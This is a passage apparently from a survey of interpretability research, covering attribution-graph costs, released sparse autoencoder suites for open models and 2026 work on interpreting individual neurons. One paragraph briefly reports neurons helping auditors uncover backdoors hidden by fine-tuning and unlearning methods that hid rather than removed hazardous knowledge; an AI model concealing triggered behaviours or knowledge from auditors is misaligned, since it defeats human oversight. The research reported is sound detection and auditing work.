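Adding more features would not solve all of this. When Ameisen and colleagues chose twelve prompts that the model completes with "during", no single feature was active on all twelve, and features became more specific as the transcoder grew. They also made the same change to the activations of the corrected replacement model and the original, then compared the effects. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction. The discrepancies grew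 with each layer, and larger transcoders did slightly worse. A larger transcoder can therefore reproduce the activations better without using the same mechanisms as the model.

Lindsey and colleagues warned against relying on the method for safety audits. Finding a worrying mechanism would be informative, but not finding one would be only modest evidence that a model is safe.

### Open models and the cost of transcoders

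Ameisen and colleagues estimated the cost of training cross-layer transcoders for two of Google's open-weight Gemma 2 models. For the 9-billion-parameter model, training a transcoder with 5 million features on 3 billion tokens would take 6.9 × 10²¹ operations, or about 3,844 hours on one Nvidia H100 chip. At an assumed $2.50 an hour, that is a little under $10,000.

Training takes about six operations per weight per token, so the compute needed depends on the number of weights and tokens. Gemma 2 9B has 42 layers and a residual stream of 3,584 numbers, so a feature needs 3,584 weights for each layer it writes to. A feature in the first layer writes to all 42 neuron layers and one in the last layer writes to only one, for an average of about 21. Five million features therefore need nearly 400 billion weights, over 40 times as many as the model has. Even so, the whole run takes about 1.6% of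 the compute used to train Gemma 2 9B on 8 trillion tokens.

Training compute would therefore not stop a well-funded group from tracing a model of this size. But Ameisen and colleagues increased the training tokens almost in proportion to the number of features, so doubling the features nearly quadruples the compute. Deeper models also need more compute, because each feature has more layers to write to.

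Anthropic released *circuit-tracer*, an open-source library for building the graphs, written by Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski of its fellowship programme. Given a model and already trained transcoders, the library computes the graph, displays it in a browser and lets the user change features to test it. This spares other researchers most of the initial work.

Groups outside Anthropic have used the method too. A joint report by Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues on the website Neuronpedia describes replications and extensions by researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Google DeepMind and Goodfire, an interpretability company. Goodfire tested its replication on a simple mechanism that researchers already understood, so it could check the results against a known answer. Researchers have no independent account of how Claude 3.5 Haiku finds a rhyme. Many experiments on open models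 have used short factual prompts and small models, such as the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2.

### Why newer models are harder to trace

A graph explains one output token, which is reasonable for completing a sentence with "Austin", but a reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before it answers. If a response has 5,000 tokens and each graph takes 1.5 hours to read, reading them all would take 7,500 hours, or about four years of full-time work. Reading graphs for only the 50 most important tokens would take 75 hours. At the success rate for Claude 3.5 Haiku, about 12 of those graphs would give satisfying insight.

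AI agents could probably do some of the reading, as Anthropic suggested in 2025. The graphs also take more computation for longer texts, because the full method needs a backward pass through the model for each active feature. Ten tokens with 235 active features each need about 2,350 passes. A token at position 5,000 needs about 1.2 million, and each pass covers 500 times as much text, so the total computation is about 250,000 times as large, ignoring the extra computation that attention needs over long texts. Ameisen and colleagues reduce the work by starting at the output and expanding only the most influential nodes. The increase would therefore be smaller in practice, but a long explanation might lose steps that matter.

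Other researchers have tackled long answers by asking an easier question. Their tools can show which words an answer depended on, but not what the model did with them. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) uses "attribution graph" to mean a graph of how each generated token depends on the prompt and the tokens before it. *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability* presents a method that handles a whole span of output at once, which cuts the computation from hours to seconds.

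A mixture of experts poses a different problem, because a change in one layer can make the router in the next layer choose different experts. Suppose two of Kimi K3's experts compete for the last of the 16 places in layer 11, with scores of 2.0 and 1.9. A researcher inhibits a feature in layer 10, and the first score falls to 1.8. Layer 11 now runs the other expert, so its output changes abruptly in a way that the graph did not include. The router in layer 12 then receives a different residual stream and may also choose different experts.

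In a mixture-of-experts model, researchers could hold the routing fixed, as they do with attention weights. The contributions would add up again, but the graph would no longer explain why the model used those experts, and experiments with fixed routing would not show how the model behaves when its routing can change. A transcoder can in principle treat all the experts in a layer as one function, so attribution graphs could still be possible for these models. Researchers would have to test how much accuracy would fall. Anthropic has not said whether Claude 3.5 Haiku is a mixture of experts.

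### Later production models

Anthropic has continued to use cross-layer transcoders on newer models. *Circuits Updates* for May 2026 describes cross-layer transcoder features for Claude Haiku 4.5, released seven months earlier. The post refers to assembling components into attribution graphs as routine work, but it shows individual features and their connections, not a full graph of an answer. Claude 3.5 Haiku is probably still the production model with the most detailed published set of attribution graphs.

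The post also shows how hard it is to label features correctly. Two features both fired on the word "green" and promoted green-related tokens, but only one changed the model's answer about the colour of grass. The other concerned numeric colour codes. The team gave Claude Opus 4.7 ten groups of three to five similar-looking features and asked it to guess which one in each group would affect the output. On a scale where 0 is perfect and random guessing averages 0.5, Opus 4.7 scored 0.457 when given only the texts that activated each feature. Adding the tokens that each feature promotes and the later features it connects to improved the score to 0.355. This was a small test of hard cases, but it shows that the texts that activate a feature, which are the usual basis for its label, can be a poor guide to what the feature does.

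### The record on the five measures

| Work | Time lag | Size gap | Coverage | Compute relative to training | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Haiku | 5 months | unknown; size undisclosed | insight on about a quarter of prompts, one token at a time | not reported | tested hypotheses; method for later research |
| *circuit-tracer*, Gemma 2 2B | about 10 months | about 260 | one token per graph | about 1%, by a rough estimate | public research tool |

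The gap for Gemma 2 2B is measured relative to DeepSeek-V3. Gemma's compute figure compares Ameisen and colleagues' estimate of 3.8 × 10²⁰ operations for a transcoder with 2 million features to a training run of 2 trillion tokens. Both studies came out within a year of the models' release, but a person still had to read each graph.

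## Open-weight models and released sparse autoencoders

The *circuit-tracer* library works on Gemma 2 2B because Google lets anyone download that model, but nobody outside Anthropic can use it on Claude 3.5 Haiku. A company that sells access to a closed model returns text, and sometimes the probabilities of a few likely tokens, but not activations. Probes, ablations and sparse autoencoders need the activations, so outside researchers can use these methods only on open-weight models. Since 2023 a few organisations have released such models and ready-made dictionaries.

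### Pythia

Most families of open models make it hard to study the effects of size, because developers change the data and the training recipe along with the parameter count. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, built Pythia to remove those differences. *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) describes transformers of eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. The team trained each size twice, once on the Pile, a public collection of English text, and once on a copy without near-duplicates. All models trained on the same version saw the same text in the same order, about 300 billion tokens each.

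The Pythia team also saved 154 checkpoints of each model. Ten cover the first 512 training steps, and the rest come every 1,000 steps, or about 2.1 billion tokens. The other open families in the team's comparison had between 1 and 30 checkpoints. Even so, Pythia's checkpoints are sparse around sudden changes. The previous-token heads that Trott studied appeared after roughly 2 billion tokens, and Pythia has no checkpoint between 1.1 and 2.1 billion tokens.

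Biderman and colleagues ran three experiments to show what the design allows:

- They rewound four of the models to a checkpoint 21 billion tokens before the end and trained them again on the same text, with masculine pronouns changed to feminine ones. Gender stereotyping fell at every size, and the 6.9-billion-parameter model went from favouring stereotypes to opposing them.
- They gave models the first 32 tokens of training passages and checked whether they continued with the next 32. The memorised passages were spread evenly through training, so a developer cannot prevent memorisation by showing a passage early.
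- They compared accuracy with how often the relevant terms had appeared in the training data. After 65,000 steps, 45% of the way through, the two became linked in models with at least 2.8 billion parameters, but largely not in smaller ones.

The last result is about scale, and it would be hard to trust if the models' training data had varied with size. None of the three experiments involved examining activations, but Tigges, Trott and others used the same models to study how circuits change with size. Pythia's weakness is the size of its largest model, which was 45 times smaller than PaLM when the suite came out and is over 230 times smaller than Kimi K3.

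### Gemma Scope

Pythia gave researchers models to study, but anyone who wanted a sparse autoencoder still had to train it. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) argued in *Gemma Scope* that the cost of training was limiting research outside industry, since sparse autoencoders are far more expensive to train than probes or steering vectors. Their team at Google DeepMind trained more than 400 autoencoders for the Gemma 2 models and released them on 31 July 2024. The set covers the residual stream, attention output and neuron-layer output at every layer of the 2- and 9-billion-parameter models, and at three layers of the 27-billion-parameter model. The total is over 2,000 if it includes versions with different numbers of active features.

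Gemma 2 9B's residual stream has 3,584 numbers per token. At four bytes each, storing them for 8 billion tokens takes roughly 100 tebibytes for one place in one layer. The project saved about 20 pebibytes of activations in total, some 200 times as much. Training a dictionary of 131,000 features took 45 milliseconds per batch of 4,096 tokens on eight of Google's chips, so 8 billion tokens would take about a day.

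The whole suite used over 20% of GPT-3's training compute, or at least 6 × 10²² operations. By the rule of thumb from the first section, that is about 13% of the compute used to train Gemma 2 2B and 9B. At the price Ameisen and colleagues assumed for an Nvidia H100 chip, the compute would cost around $90,000, excluding storage and engineers' time. A university could conceivably afford that, but few universities have 20 pebibytes of fast disk.

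The dictionaries came out soon after the models. Google had released the 9- and 27-billion-parameter versions in June, according to *Smaller, Safer, More Transparent* (Nanda, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024), and announced the 2-billion-parameter one on the same day as the dictionaries. The team worked for Google, so it could start before the models were public.

Lieberum and colleagues trained most of the dictionaries on base models, which only continue text, but people mostly use chat versions. When they replaced activations in the chat version of Gemma 2 9B with the dictionaries' reconstructions, the base dictionaries did little damage to its predictions, only slightly more than dictionaries trained on the chat model.

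### Llama Scope and DeepSeek R1

In October 2024 a team led from Fudan University in Shanghai released a similar suite for Llama 3.1 8B, which Meta had published in July. *Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024) describes 256 autoencoders, with two dictionary sizes at each of four positions in all 32 layers. The autoencoders at one of the four positions are transcoders. Unlike Google, the team trained on public text, so others can repeat the work from the beginning.

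The language model GPT-4o read the 20 passages that most strongly activated each of several hundred sampled features and graded how clear the pattern was. Checking by hand, He and colleagues found that about 10% of features had no discernible meaning. The true share is probably higher, because they looked only at the strongest activations. As with Claude 3 Sonnet, a larger dictionary added concepts. For example, a larger dictionary had a feature for Brexit, while the closest match in the smaller version was a general feature for historical movements.

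Goodfire worked with much larger models but covered less of each. It released dictionaries for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 (*Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B*), and then two for DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model with 671 billion parameters. *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model* describes the R1 dictionaries as the first public ones for any model of that scale. Most independent researchers cannot run R1, so Goodfire also uploaded a database of the passages that activate each feature most strongly (*DeepSeek R1 SAE l37*). The database shows what a feature responds to, but testing what the feature does still requires running the model.

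### Gemma Scope 2 and Qwen-Scope

Google DeepMind released its second suite on 19 December 2025, for all five sizes of Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) reports about 110 petabytes of storage, five times the first suite's, and over 1 trillion trained parameters. The five models have 188 layers in total. With three positions per layer, four settings, and both base and chat versions, the suite has about 4,500 autoencoders, not counting transcoders or the extra sizes at selected layers.

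*Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) includes cross-layer transcoders, the kind Anthropic used to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, only for the two smallest models. Cross-layer transcoders take a lot of compute in deeper models. The larger models have ordinary transcoders, which can also be used to produce attribution graphs, but in the team's test on one prompt, those graphs needed more nodes to account for the same share of the influence.

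The dictionaries are also much smaller than those companies have trained for their own products. They have up to 262,000 features at most layers and up to 1 million at four layers of each model. If Gemma 3 follows the pattern Templeton and colleagues found in Claude 3 Sonnet, even the widest dictionaries would probably miss most concepts that appear less than once in a million tokens.

According to Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, the team had already turned away from fundamental research on autoencoders but still hoped the tools would be useful. Others have since continued the work. David Chanin trained a dictionary for Gemma 4 31B, which Neuronpedia hosts under the title *Gemma 4 SAEs*.

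Alibaba's Qwen team published its own suite in May 2026. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) covers seven models with 1.7 to 35 billion parameters, two of them mixtures of experts. It provides two dictionaries for every layer, 544 in total. The team used the dictionaries for debugging. When a Qwen3 model answered an English prompt partly in Chinese, the researchers ranked the active features, found one for Chinese text and suppressed it, and the Chinese disappeared. They then penalised such features during training so that models would switch languages less often.

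*Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) notes that Qwen-Scope covers only the residual stream, mostly of base models, and relies on private training data. The paper adds sparse autoencoders for the chat versions of three Qwen3 models, trained at three positions on public data.

| Release | Models | Autoencoders | Reported compute or storage | Months after the model |
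|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope, July 2024 | Gemma 2 2B and 9B; part of 27B | over 400, or over 2,000 with variants | over 20% of GPT-3's compute; 20 pebibytes | 0 to 1 |
| Llama Scope, October 2024 | Llama 3.1 8B | 256 | – | 3 |
| Goodfire, April 2025 | DeepSeek R1, 671B | 2 | – | 3 |
| Gemma Scope 2, December 2025 | Gemma 3, 270M to 27B | about 4,500 | 110 petabytes | 9 for most sizes |
| Qwen-Scope, May 2026 | seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models, 1.7B to 35B | 544 | – | 13 for Qwen3; a few for Qwen3.5 |

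### Shared tools and the models they reach

A dictionary is only useful to someone who can run the model and read its activations. TransformerLens, a Python library that Neel Nanda started in 2022, loads open models in a standard form and lets the user read or overwrite any activation while the model runs. It made it possible to run experiments such as activation patching in a few lines of code, but the user still needs a computer with enough memory to hold the model.

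At two bytes per parameter, a 27-billion-parameter model takes 54 gigabytes, which fits on one 80-gigabyte chip. A 405-billion-parameter model takes 810 gigabytes, which needs at least eleven. This is probably one reason so much open work stops at around 30 billion parameters.

The nnsight library, from David Bau's group at Northeastern University, addresses this by letting researchers run experiments remotely. A researcher writes the intervention on a laptop and sends it to the National Deep Inference Fabric, a service with US government funding that keeps large open models running and returns the requested activations. The service has hosted Llama 3.1 405B, so a graduate student can train a probe or ablate an attention head on a model of that size. Training a full set of autoencoders would still need far more computation and storage than such a service offers one user.

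Neuronpedia requires no programming. Its *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) lets visitors look up features in a browser, and the site offers steering and circuit tracing. Companies with closed models also use the site. In October 2026 Anthropic published an improved method for reading concepts from a model's middle layers, with code and a Neuronpedia demonstration on the open model Qwen3.6-27B.

Hosted services can also disappear. Goodfire offered a web interface for steering Llama 3 through its features, but according to a note on Goodfire's *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders*, the company had deprecated the demo and its programming interface by February 2026. Anyone who has downloaded a model and its dictionaries can keep using them.

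### The double lag

Outside researchers wait twice, first for an open model that resembles the closed ones and then for a dictionary. Reasoning models make a good example because the dates are clear:

1. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview without its parameters.
2. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, an open model with similar abilities, after four months.
3. In April 2025 Goodfire released its two dictionaries for R1, after another three months.

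The total is seven months. At Epoch AI's rate, the compute used for frontier models grew about 2.6-fold in that time. OpenAI released o3, a successor to o1, in the same month as the dictionaries. Seven months is close to the best case, since Goodfire covered a single layer and most researchers could not run the model.

For a complete set of dictionaries, the lag is longer. Google trained Gemma 3 27B on 14 trillion tokens, which by the rule of thumb took about 2.3 × 10²⁴ operations, close to the figure for PaLM in April 2022. Measured by training compute, the model was almost three years behind the frontier when it came out in March 2025. Gemma Scope 2 followed nine months later, bringing the lag to 44 months. This figure overstates the lag in ability, because developers had learned to get much more out of the same compute. The lag in ability is probably between seven and 44 months.

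Researchers then need time to use a dictionary. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* uses Gemma Scope 2 to study what further training changes inside a model. It came out in May 2026, 14 months after most of the Gemma 3 models were released.

### Replication and shared baselines

Disagreements about results are easier to settle when everyone has the same autoencoders. For example, *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) ran one test on 44 released autoencoders, including ones from both Gemma Scope suites, Llama Scope and OpenAI's work on GPT-2. A Gemma Scope autoencoder for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B left 24% of the variance in the activations unexplained, or 30% by a second measure that sets aside the effect of a few extremely large activations. A misleadingly good score would be hard to notice if each team tested only its own autoencoders.

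Public autoencoders also allowed researchers to collect evidence against the method. Other groups can rerun Google DeepMind's test on harmful requests because Gemma 2 and its autoencoders are public, but nobody outside Anthropic or OpenAI can do the same with the autoencoders for Claude 3 Sonnet or GPT-4.

Google and Alibaba trained their dictionaries on private text, so outsiders can test them but can't retrain them under the same conditions to see whether the same features appear again. Llama Scope is easier to replicate.

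### Concentration on a few models

Released dictionaries also influence which models researchers study. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) used transcoders from several sources, all for Gemma, Llama or Qwen models. Researchers who need a dictionary that hasn't been released have to train it themselves. *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models* (2026), which appeared four months before Qwen-Scope, trained its own autoencoders for two small Qwen3 models.

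Researchers sometimes do not know which tools are available. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reported that no transcoders were publicly available for Llama 3.1 8B, although Llama Scope had described a set a year earlier.

Having many researchers study the same model is partly useful, because their results accumulate. But they could mistake a peculiarity of Gemma 2 for a fact about language models in general, since Xu found that circuits can differ between model families.

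The pseudonymous LessWrong author testingthewaters raised the same doubt in November 2026 about recent work on open models. It applies with more force to closed models, whose designs are secret. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (2026) calls it unfortunate that nobody knows whether the techniques apply to companies' unpublished architectures, but expects at least some to transfer.

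The dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4 give that expectation some support, since they show that the method works on closed models. They don't show that particular findings carry over from open models. Finding a feature that detects scams in Gemma 3, for example, doesn't show whether Claude has one, and only the companies' own researchers can check.

### The record on the five measures

| Work | Time lag | Size gap | Coverage | Compute relative to training | Use |
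|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biderman and colleagues, Pythia | none; trained for research | 45 | none; supplies models to study | not applicable | standard models for studies of size and training |
| Lieberum and colleagues, Gemma Scope | 0 to 1 month | 60 for the 9B model | every layer of two models | about 13%, by a rough estimate | shared baseline for tests of autoencoders |
| He and colleagues, Llama Scope | 3 months | about 70 | every layer of one model; about 10% of sampled features unreadable | – | public dictionaries that others can retrain |
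| Goodfire, DeepSeek R1 | 3 months | 1 | one layer | – | public dictionaries and example texts |
| McDougall and colleagues, Gemma Scope 2 | 9 months | about 40 | every layer of five sizes | – | studies of fine-tuning |
| *Qwen-Scope* | a few months to 13 months | about 30 | residual stream at every layer of seven models | – | debugging and training by the developer |

The 2023 and 2024 gaps use PaLM's parameter count, the R1 gap uses DeepSeek's own 671 billion parameters, and the last two use 1 trillion. Except for R1, each gap is for the largest model that the suite covers in full. Between the two Google suites, the gap for complete coverage narrowed from 60 to about 40, but the time lag grew from one month to nine.

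## The return to individual neurons in 2026

Companies trained dictionaries for their models because researchers had concluded years earlier that they could not interpret a language model's individual neurons. In 2026 several groups re-examined the neurons and found them much easier to interpret than that conclusion implied.

### Why researchers gave up on neurons

According to Shone and Dunlap (2026) in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, three observations had discouraged researchers from studying individual neurons. A single neuron often fires on several unrelated inputs. Networks seem to represent the same concept differently from one layer to the next. Recalling a fact seems to take many neurons at once, so no single neuron holds it.

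Hand grading had also given discouraging results for neurons. Bricken and colleagues had a person score the neurons and dictionary features of their one-layer model on a scale up to 14. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the grader could not form any hypothesis about it, while the median feature scored 12.

In May 2023 Steven Bills, Nick Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI automated the grading in *Language Models Can Explain Neurons in Language Models*. They had GPT-4 describe all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL in three steps:

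1. Explain: GPT-4 reads passages that activated the neuron strongly, with the activation marked at each token, and writes a short description.
2. Simulate: GPT-4 reads other passages along with the description, but without the real activations, and estimates the activation at each token on a scale from 0 to 10.
3. Score: a program calculates the correlation between the estimated and real activations. A perfect description scores 1 and a useless one scores about 0.

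Suppose a neuron fires only on the word "boat". In a four-token text where the third token is "boat" and the fourth is "ship", its activations are 0, 0, 8 and 0. If GPT-4 describes it as a neuron for vessels, the simulated activations might be 0, 0, 8 and 8. The correlation between the two sets is 0.58, although most people would find the description reasonable.

When the passages included some that activated the neuron strongly, about 1.7% of neurons scored above 0.7, which corresponds to explaining about half the variance. When the passages were all random, 0.2% did. Cammarata, who started the project, quoted the 1.7% figure as the project's most generous measure in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, the essay that reopened the question in October 2026.

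Descriptions scored higher when a larger model wrote them, though GPT-4 still did worse than people. Scores fell as the model being explained grew, partly because neurons in later layers were harder to describe. The method could therefore keep up only if larger describing models raised scores more than larger explained models lowered them. In 2023, the best model available could explain very little of a far smaller model that was four years old.

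### Second thoughts about cats and cars

Cammarata had also worked with Olah and colleagues on the 2020 article that made InceptionV1's polysemantic neurons famous. By 2026 he was at Goodfire. In the essay, which he calls a working hypothesis, he withdrew the article's interpretation of those neurons.

The best-known example was neuron 4e:55, which responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. 高 (2026), in *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, a report for the Chinese technology site LeiPhone, describes a new reading in which the neuron detects V shapes, including a fox's pointed face and the spray from a fireboat, and round things suppress it. Cammarata's team found this by keeping the visualization search close to the activations that real images produce, and by looking at what suppresses the neuron as well as what excites it. Earlier visualizations had shown whiskers and fur,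 probably because ImageNet has so many pictures of cats and dogs.

The 2020 article also showed a circuit in which a car feature fed into several dog neurons. The researchers interpreted this as superposition, in which the network spreads the car feature across unrelated neurons so that later neurons can recover it. When Cammarata's team used AI agents to trace and ablate the circuit, they found that the supposed dog neurons detect objects that face the camera and look the same on both sides. Cammarata argues that no later neuron uses the combination that superposition would require, and knows of no other published circuit like it.

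These readings are plausible, but a category as broad as "V shapes" could cover many pairs of unrelated objects. The fireboat is some evidence for the V-shape reading, because it is neither a cat nor a car. A blind test like the one Cammarata ran on the curve detectors would be stronger evidence.

Cammarata attributes the hard-to-interpret neurons in InceptionV1's later layers mainly to its architecture, with weak tools making the problem worse. He retrained the model with changes that later designers had introduced to help deep layers learn, keeping its size and training data the same. The share of interpretable neurons in the last layer rose from almost none to between 99% and 100%. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and found them broadly interpretable throughout. A small version might have one neuron for cars in general, while a large one had neurons for particular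 kinds of car.

In the most extreme test, his team cut layer 3b, which had contained the ten curve detectors, from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network from scratch. The team reports that all ten neurons were interpretable and that a single neuron for curves and rings replaced the ten detectors for different orientations. Cammarata argues that superposition should have packed unrelated features into so small a layer. However, the toy network that Elhage and colleagues built packed features together only when they were rare. Curves appear in almost every photograph, so this test may not distinguish the two theories.

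Other evidence on image models is less favourable. Zimmermann and colleagues had found units in modern networks no easier to interpret than those in InceptionV1. Cammarata's team had better visualizations and AI agents, which could explain why its results differed. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* reports that in AlexNet, neurons gave less complete and less understandable explanations than principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most. AlexNet is older than InceptionV1, so this result is weak evidence about modern designs.

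### Neurons with two poles

Most current language models use gated neurons, which multiply two sums. For a residual stream x, the activation is

a = SiLU(g·x) × (u·x)

and the neuron adds a·w to the stream, where g, u and w are learned lists of weights. The SiLU function leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns very negative ones into values near zero, so g·x acts as a gate. If g·x is 4 and u·x is 2, the activation is about 7.9. If u·x is −2, the activation is about −7.9, and the neuron pushes the stream in the opposite direction. One neuron can therefore have two jobs, one for each sign, and Cammarata counts each sign separately as a pole.

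In preliminary audits of Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, he estimated that about 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. The model has about 1.6 million neurons, so roughly 65,000 to 130,000 poles are not yet understood. According to the essay, models with trillions of parameters, such as Kimi K3, gave similar results.

He attributes much of the remaining apparent polysemanticity to "recursive generalization", in which a neuron branches out to new patterns during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then also "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Without this history, the patterns would seem unrelated.

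Cammarata warns against relying on the 90% figure, which depends on how weak an activation can be and still count, and on what counts as one job. His tools also made mistakes in the other direction. One attributed several unrelated jobs to a Titanic neuron because it examined only the preceding words, when the neuron was often signalling that "boat" came next.

The 90% and the 1.7% measure different things. OpenAI's score measured how well a description predicted activations token by token, while the audit tested whether a pole's activations share a function. The networks also differ. GPT-2 has no gates, and Christopher Potts of Stanford University argues in *Methodological disaster zone*, his commentary on a song he wrote about the field, that gates make a neuron layer resemble a sparse autoencoder. If he is right, newer, gated models already do some of what a separate dictionary was meant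 to do.

Using a model's own neurons would save the cost of training sparse autoencoders, because the neurons come with the model. Potts estimates that the compute to train the first Gemma Scope suite again would cost $210,000 to $350,000. This is more than the $90,000 estimated earlier because he assumes slower chips.

### Goodfire's tests on Qwen3.6

The essay's technical companion, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), appeared on 10 November. Curt Tigges, who also led the 2024 study of circuits in Pythia, and four co-authors studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture of experts with 35 billion parameters, about 3 billion of them active for each token. They asked whether a network uses its weak activations, whether a neuron has a manageable number of roles, and whether a short description can predict what it does.

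Keeping only the strongest 7.8% of activations in the selected experts for each token, and setting the rest to zero, raised the model's loss by 2.9%. If the original loss were 2 nats per token, the increase would be 0.058 nats, so the model would give the correct token about 6% less probability on average. Most of a neuron's influence came from activations in the top or bottom 3% of its range.

They then grouped each neuron's important activations by computation instead of by topic. Two activations belong to the same mode if similar upstream neurons caused them and similar downstream neurons used them. Most neurons had only one mode, or one that mattered far more than the others. A neuron for Colorado, for example, had a rare second mode for tornadoes.

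Finally, AI agents ran experiments on each neuron and wrote a description, which the researchers tested in three ways:

- A language model used the description to tell passages that activated the neuron from random text, with 95% accuracy.
- A simulation of the neuron's strong activations, based on the description, undid 73% of the damage that could be repaired after ablating the neuron. If ablation raised the loss by 1 unit and a perfect simulation would undo 0.8 of it, a score of 73% means undoing 0.58.
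- A language model wrote new text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

The last test is the most convincing, because a vague description would not be enough to beat 10 billion tokens. The first test is easy to pass, since random text rarely resembles what a neuron responds to. Suppose a neuron fires on one passage in a thousand, and the judge is right 95% of the time both on passages where it fires and on passages where it doesn't. Among a million passages, the judge would find 950 of the 1,000 where the neuron fires and wrongly flag about 50,000 others.

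The simulation test is closest to the method Bills and colleagues used in 2023, but it covers only strong activations. Nobody has yet applied both methods to the same neurons, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement since 2023 comes from better explainers.

### What a neuron adds to the output

A neuron's effect depends on both its activation and the list of numbers w that it adds to the residual stream. Shone and Dunlap, working in Anthropic's fellowship programme, studied w.

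To translate w into words, the researchers used Anthropic's J-lens. Elie explains in *J-space, open models* that the method involves nudging the residual stream at some layer, recording how the final layer moves, and averaging this over many positions and prompts to get a matrix J for that layer. Multiplying w by J and then by the model's output table gives a score for every token, showing which tokens the neuron makes more likely.

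One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B promotes the token "John" both on a question about password-cracking software, for the program John the Ripper, and on one about the Bible, for the author of the fourth Gospel. It looks polysemantic because it fires on such different topics. A published automated description of when the neuron fires does not mention John.

Across the sampled cases, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. Neurons' outputs kept roughly the same meaning when moved to other layers across most of the network. Making the model get a fact wrong usually took changes to many neurons, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. These results partly answer all three old objections. Monitoring a model is still difficult in practice, because someone who sees only that the "John" neuron is active can't tell a hacker from a Bible reader.

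Shone and Dunlap's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026) tested individual neurons on safety tasks in open models. Neurons chosen by the passages that activate them and by their outputs detected harmful text better than searches for keywords or similar passages, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering the model with neurons worked about as well as using trained methods. Neurons also helped an auditor find behaviours that fine-tuning had hidden in a model, including backdoors, which only a particular trigger sets off. Most of the tested methods for making a model unlearn hazardous cybersecurity knowledge hid the knowledge instead of removing it.

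Because there is no dictionary to train, researchers can also run an experiment on every neuron in a model. The *Neuron Persona Library* pushed each of Qwen3-8B's 442,368 neurons up and then down, and asked the model "Who are you?" each time. In 34,220 of the 884,736 replies, or about 4%, the model claimed to be somebody or something other than an AI. Pushing one neuron made it claim to be a smallpox virus. A language model labelled the replies without human checks. The pushes were up to 1.25 times as large as the typical residual stream, far more than a neuron normally adds, so the results show more about what large pushes can do to the model than about what its neurons usually do.

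### Falling shares and rising counts

Goodfire's figure of 7.8% comes from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), published under a pseudonym, repeated the measurement on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. It counted how many neurons each model had to keep per token for its loss to rise by no more than 2.9%.

In all four families of dense models (those without experts), the share of neurons needed per token shrank as the models grew. In Gemma 3 it fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed per token rose about twentyfold, from 14,000 to 286,000.

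| Family | Sizes | Growth in parameters | Neurons needed per token | Growth in neurons needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 100-fold | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 23-fold | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 7-fold | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 4-fold | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

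The falling share should make neurons easier to label, because a neuron that the network needs on fewer tokens has a narrower job. *Neurons in Large Language Models* (2024) had reported similar evidence from Meta's OPT models, which have up to 66 billion parameters. In some early layers of the largest model, more than 70% of neurons never fired on a large and varied collection of text, and many of the others detected particular tokens or short phrases.

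Explaining an answer takes longer as the number of neurons needed rises. At one second per neuron, reading the labels of the neurons behind a single token would take under four hours for the smallest Gemma 3 and about 79 hours for the largest, and a long answer has thousands of tokens. In every family, though, the number of neurons needed grew more slowly than the number of parameters.

The measurement probably exaggerates the problem somewhat. It keeps the strongest activations, which are not always the relevant ones, and larger models have a lower loss, so 2.9% allows them less error in absolute terms. A single decision can also depend on far fewer neurons than general text prediction does. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons give explanations as sparse as those from sparse autoencoders. About 100 neurons were enough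 to control whether a model made verbs agree with their subjects. On the Dallas question that Lindsey and colleagues had traced in Claude 3.5 Haiku, small groups of neurons represented the step from city to state.

inneratom-ai also questioned the 7.8%. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B has a shared expert that runs on every token, and Goodfire left it intact and out of the count. Including it raises the share to about 18%. This fits a shared expert of 512 neurons, since 320 + 512 is 18% of 4,096 + 512. If one ranks all the neurons together, 12% are enough to stay within the same loss.

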